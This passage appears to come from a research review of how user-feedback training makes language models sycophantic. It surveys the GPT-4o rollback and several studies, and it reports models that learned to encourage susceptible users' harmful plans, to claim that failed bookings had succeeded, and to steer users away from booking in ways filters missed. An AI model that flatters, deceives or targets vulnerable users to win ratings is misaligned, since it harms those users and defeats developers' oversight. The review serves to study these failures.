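The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were a weak check because OpenAI's user trials, which rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, partly measured the same reactions that OpenAI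 had just trained the model to earn.

OpenAI doesn't describe who gave the ratings, so its account can't show whether heavy users, or people who wanted emotional support, had an outsized effect. It also leaves open how strongly people in general prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such a preference in three datasets. They used an AI grader to rate how far each response went along with the user's claims, then compared the preferred response with the alternative:

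| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is fairly weak, and some of it is harmless, because a model should agree with a user who is right. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but more often the less agreeable one in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the people and the task both matter, since Chatbot Arena voters pick a personal favourite, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The datasets also contain different requests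 and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the people or the task.

In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, a model optimised as hard as in the rent example (β = 0.1) would give the more agreeable one 97% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This effect required no further training, so a company could make a model more sycophantic just by adding a memory feature.

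### Singling out a susceptible minority

Average preferences can hide a small group of users whom the model learns to treat differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this by training Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned to do |
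|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Describes a temptation, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

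A language model played each user and rated the responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, updated the model being trained and collected new conversations. When every user's ratings rewarded harmful behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

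Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users gave high ratings when the model encouraged their harmful plans, and the others didn't. The model could read background notes that portrayed susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

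The selection rule may help explain how so few users had so much influence. Only 6.25% of conversations become positive examples, so if the ranking covers all users together and the susceptible 2% give the highest ratings, they could supply 32% of those examples. Because the notes are part of the model's context, it can also learn to make the same response likely for one kind of user and unlikely for another.

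Further tests, in which half the users were susceptible, showed that the model could use almost any clue to single them out. In one test, the notes described susceptible users as liking red and the others as liking blue, without mentioning gullibility. The model learned to single out the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called susceptible users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

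In another test, susceptible users and other users opened with identical messages, so the model could only infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Removing user IDs from the training data therefore doesn't prevent targeting, and the model also harms some users who never rewarded harmful behavior.

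The cause differs between settings. In the therapy chats, the result depended on who gave the feedback, because only some users rewarded encouragement. In the booking chats, the problem was that users couldn't see the booking had failed, so even a perfectly representative group would have rated a false confirmation highly. The researchers also optimised hard in every setting, training until ratings stopped rising and evaluating the highest-rated version.

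The experiments were deliberately set up to favour bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues present their results as evidence that such behaviour can emerge, not as an estimate of how common it is. A few real users might also cause bad behaviour on purpose, since *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's responses.

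### When the model can't tell users apart

Targeting depends on clues about what each user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what a model learns when those clues are mostly missing. They used RLVER, a method for training empathetic chatbots in which a language model plays a user with a private goal, and that user's emotional reaction is the reward. In about 25% of the standard profiles, the user privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each mix.

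The models were tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't fault them for anything. The original model endorsed 34% of the posters readers had blamed and 61% of those they had cleared. Endorsement of blamed posters rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in the training mix.

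The model could have become worse at recognising fault, or merely more willing to endorse people. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here *H* is the share of cleared posters the model endorses, *F* is the share of blamed posters it endorses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower *c* means it endorses posters more readily.

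Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered *c* by 0.46 and raised *d*′ by 0.12, according to one of the two main AI judges. Applied to the original model's rates, those changes would raise endorsement of blamed posters from 34% to about 49%, and of cleared posters from 61% to about 79%. The trained model could still distinguish the groups, but it had lowered its standard for both. One would expect this kind of averaging when training combines people with different wishes and the model can't tell which person wants what.

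This experiment isolates the effect of who gave the feedback better than Meta's or OpenAI's evidence does. Training without validation-seekers left the Qwen model's endorsement rate almost unchanged, however far the model moved from its starting point. Among models that had moved equally far, those trained with more validation-seekers endorsed more people, so harder optimisation doesn't explain the result.

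Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional reaction with an AI rating of the whole conversation, which didn't take the user's private goal as input. Among blamed posters who asked for honesty, this reduced the gap in endorsement between the 50% and 0% mixes from 17.4 to 13.1 points. But the rating still reflected the user's reactions during the conversation, so it wasn't fully independent of them.

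When the model could see each user's goal during training, it treated particular users differently, much as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but endorsed other blamed posters less often than the original model did. Hiding the goal spreads the unwarranted approval across all users.

The size of the effect is less certain. The training users were all simulated, and most of the evidence comes from one small model. When posters asked for honesty, the rise measured with a more lenient AI judge was only about one point for each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. Five of six usable public models trained for empathy were also more likely than their original versions to endorse blamed posters who asked for honesty, but those models differ from the originals in several other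 ways.

### Thanks for failed work

In all these cases, feedback made models more pleasing but often less reliable. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, looked for conditions in which feedback makes a model better at its job. Two small Qwen models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) worked on 30 tasks a day, and each night training reinforced the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp did 127 such runs, each lasting up to a year.

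Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The judge could be the true outcome, the model itself, or a separate small model that read the shopper's reaction. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new tasks after 14 days:

| Judge | Shopper's reactions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Plain | 14 |
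| The true outcome | Plain | 63 |
| The model itself | Plain | 27 |
| First reaction reader | Plain | 40 |
| Second reaction reader | Realistic, often polite | 23 |
| Third reaction reader | Realistic, often polite | 45 |

Feedback clearly helped when the reactions were plain. Four of the five runs with the first reader ended with scores of 34–59, although each learned from at most seven attempts. When the model learned from its own judgment, its score averaged 55 after a week, but most of the gain then disappeared. The learned behavior was also quite simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of tasks. After training on the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but the products matched no better than before.

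Politeness was the main problem for the second reader. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the highest possible score. In three of the five runs, the model learned from such reactions on the first night, and its score fell to 0–3 and never recovered. In the other two, the score reached 55 and 57.

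The third reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, almost as high as runs trained on the true outcome. But it also ignored many real approvals, so these runs learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, their scores had dropped to 9–22 even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were successes, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

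Reading users' reactions carefully can't make up for what the users don't know. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the model had done what they asked. They sincerely thanked it after many failures, and 80% of the conversations that the third reader accepted had failed. Training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so the reactions don't explain the whole drop. The clearest difference was on airline tasks, where success rose from 28% to 35% with true outcomes but fell from 25% to 2% with customers' reactions.

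In the shop, the failures were caused by polite users combined with a signal that counted thanks as success. In customer service, users not knowing the result was enough to cause failures. The training schedule made mistakes more damaging, because a run with a reaction reader learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so one bad example could outweigh the others. Of the seven such runs that learned from a failure that night, six ended at 0–3.

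Larger models with more feedback might be less fragile. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail with them, so the shopping results aren't an independent test of the third reader.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Meta's main safeguards were separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a small weight on the heart reward. At a weight of 0.1, the model kept about a third of the gain in hearts and avoided the repetitive goodbyes, but the share of its responses containing "bye" still almost tripled. Violations rose slightly despite the safety reward. The heart reward also penalised some appropriate refusals, as WildReward did before its labels were corrected. A filter for such examples made only a marginal difference.

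Meta had more success in keeping response length stable. It made sure that the heart reward correlated only weakly with length, and the average response length changed by no more than 2%. This suggests that developers can prevent a shortcut if they anticipate it. To control the goodbyes, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but leaves this to future work.

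Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but the model could still learn from borderline conversations that the filter missed. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

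Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting these problems. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model Williams and colleagues trained scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment stayed within about four points of the original on a sycophancy benchmark, while their endorsement of blamed posters rose by 6 to 25 points. A better test would compare replies to people who are right with replies to people who are wrong, and use conversations like those in the training data.

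After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days and then restored the earlier version over about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to invite some users to try new versions early. OpenAI's account appeared a week after the release, so it has no evidence on whether these measures work. Early trials could repeat the problem of user mix, since volunteers may be unusually keen on the chatbot.

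Users can't easily protect themselves by asking for honesty. Zhang and colleagues added a request to the Reddit posts that the model tell the poster directly if they were in the wrong. Training with validation-seekers still raised endorsement of blamed posters by 11 points, compared with 13 without the request.

In the same experiment, leaving validation-seekers out of training almost completely prevented the rise. But the researchers had specified every simulated user's goals. A company would have to infer from real users' conversations who wants validation, and Zhang and colleagues found that the opening message was a poor guide.
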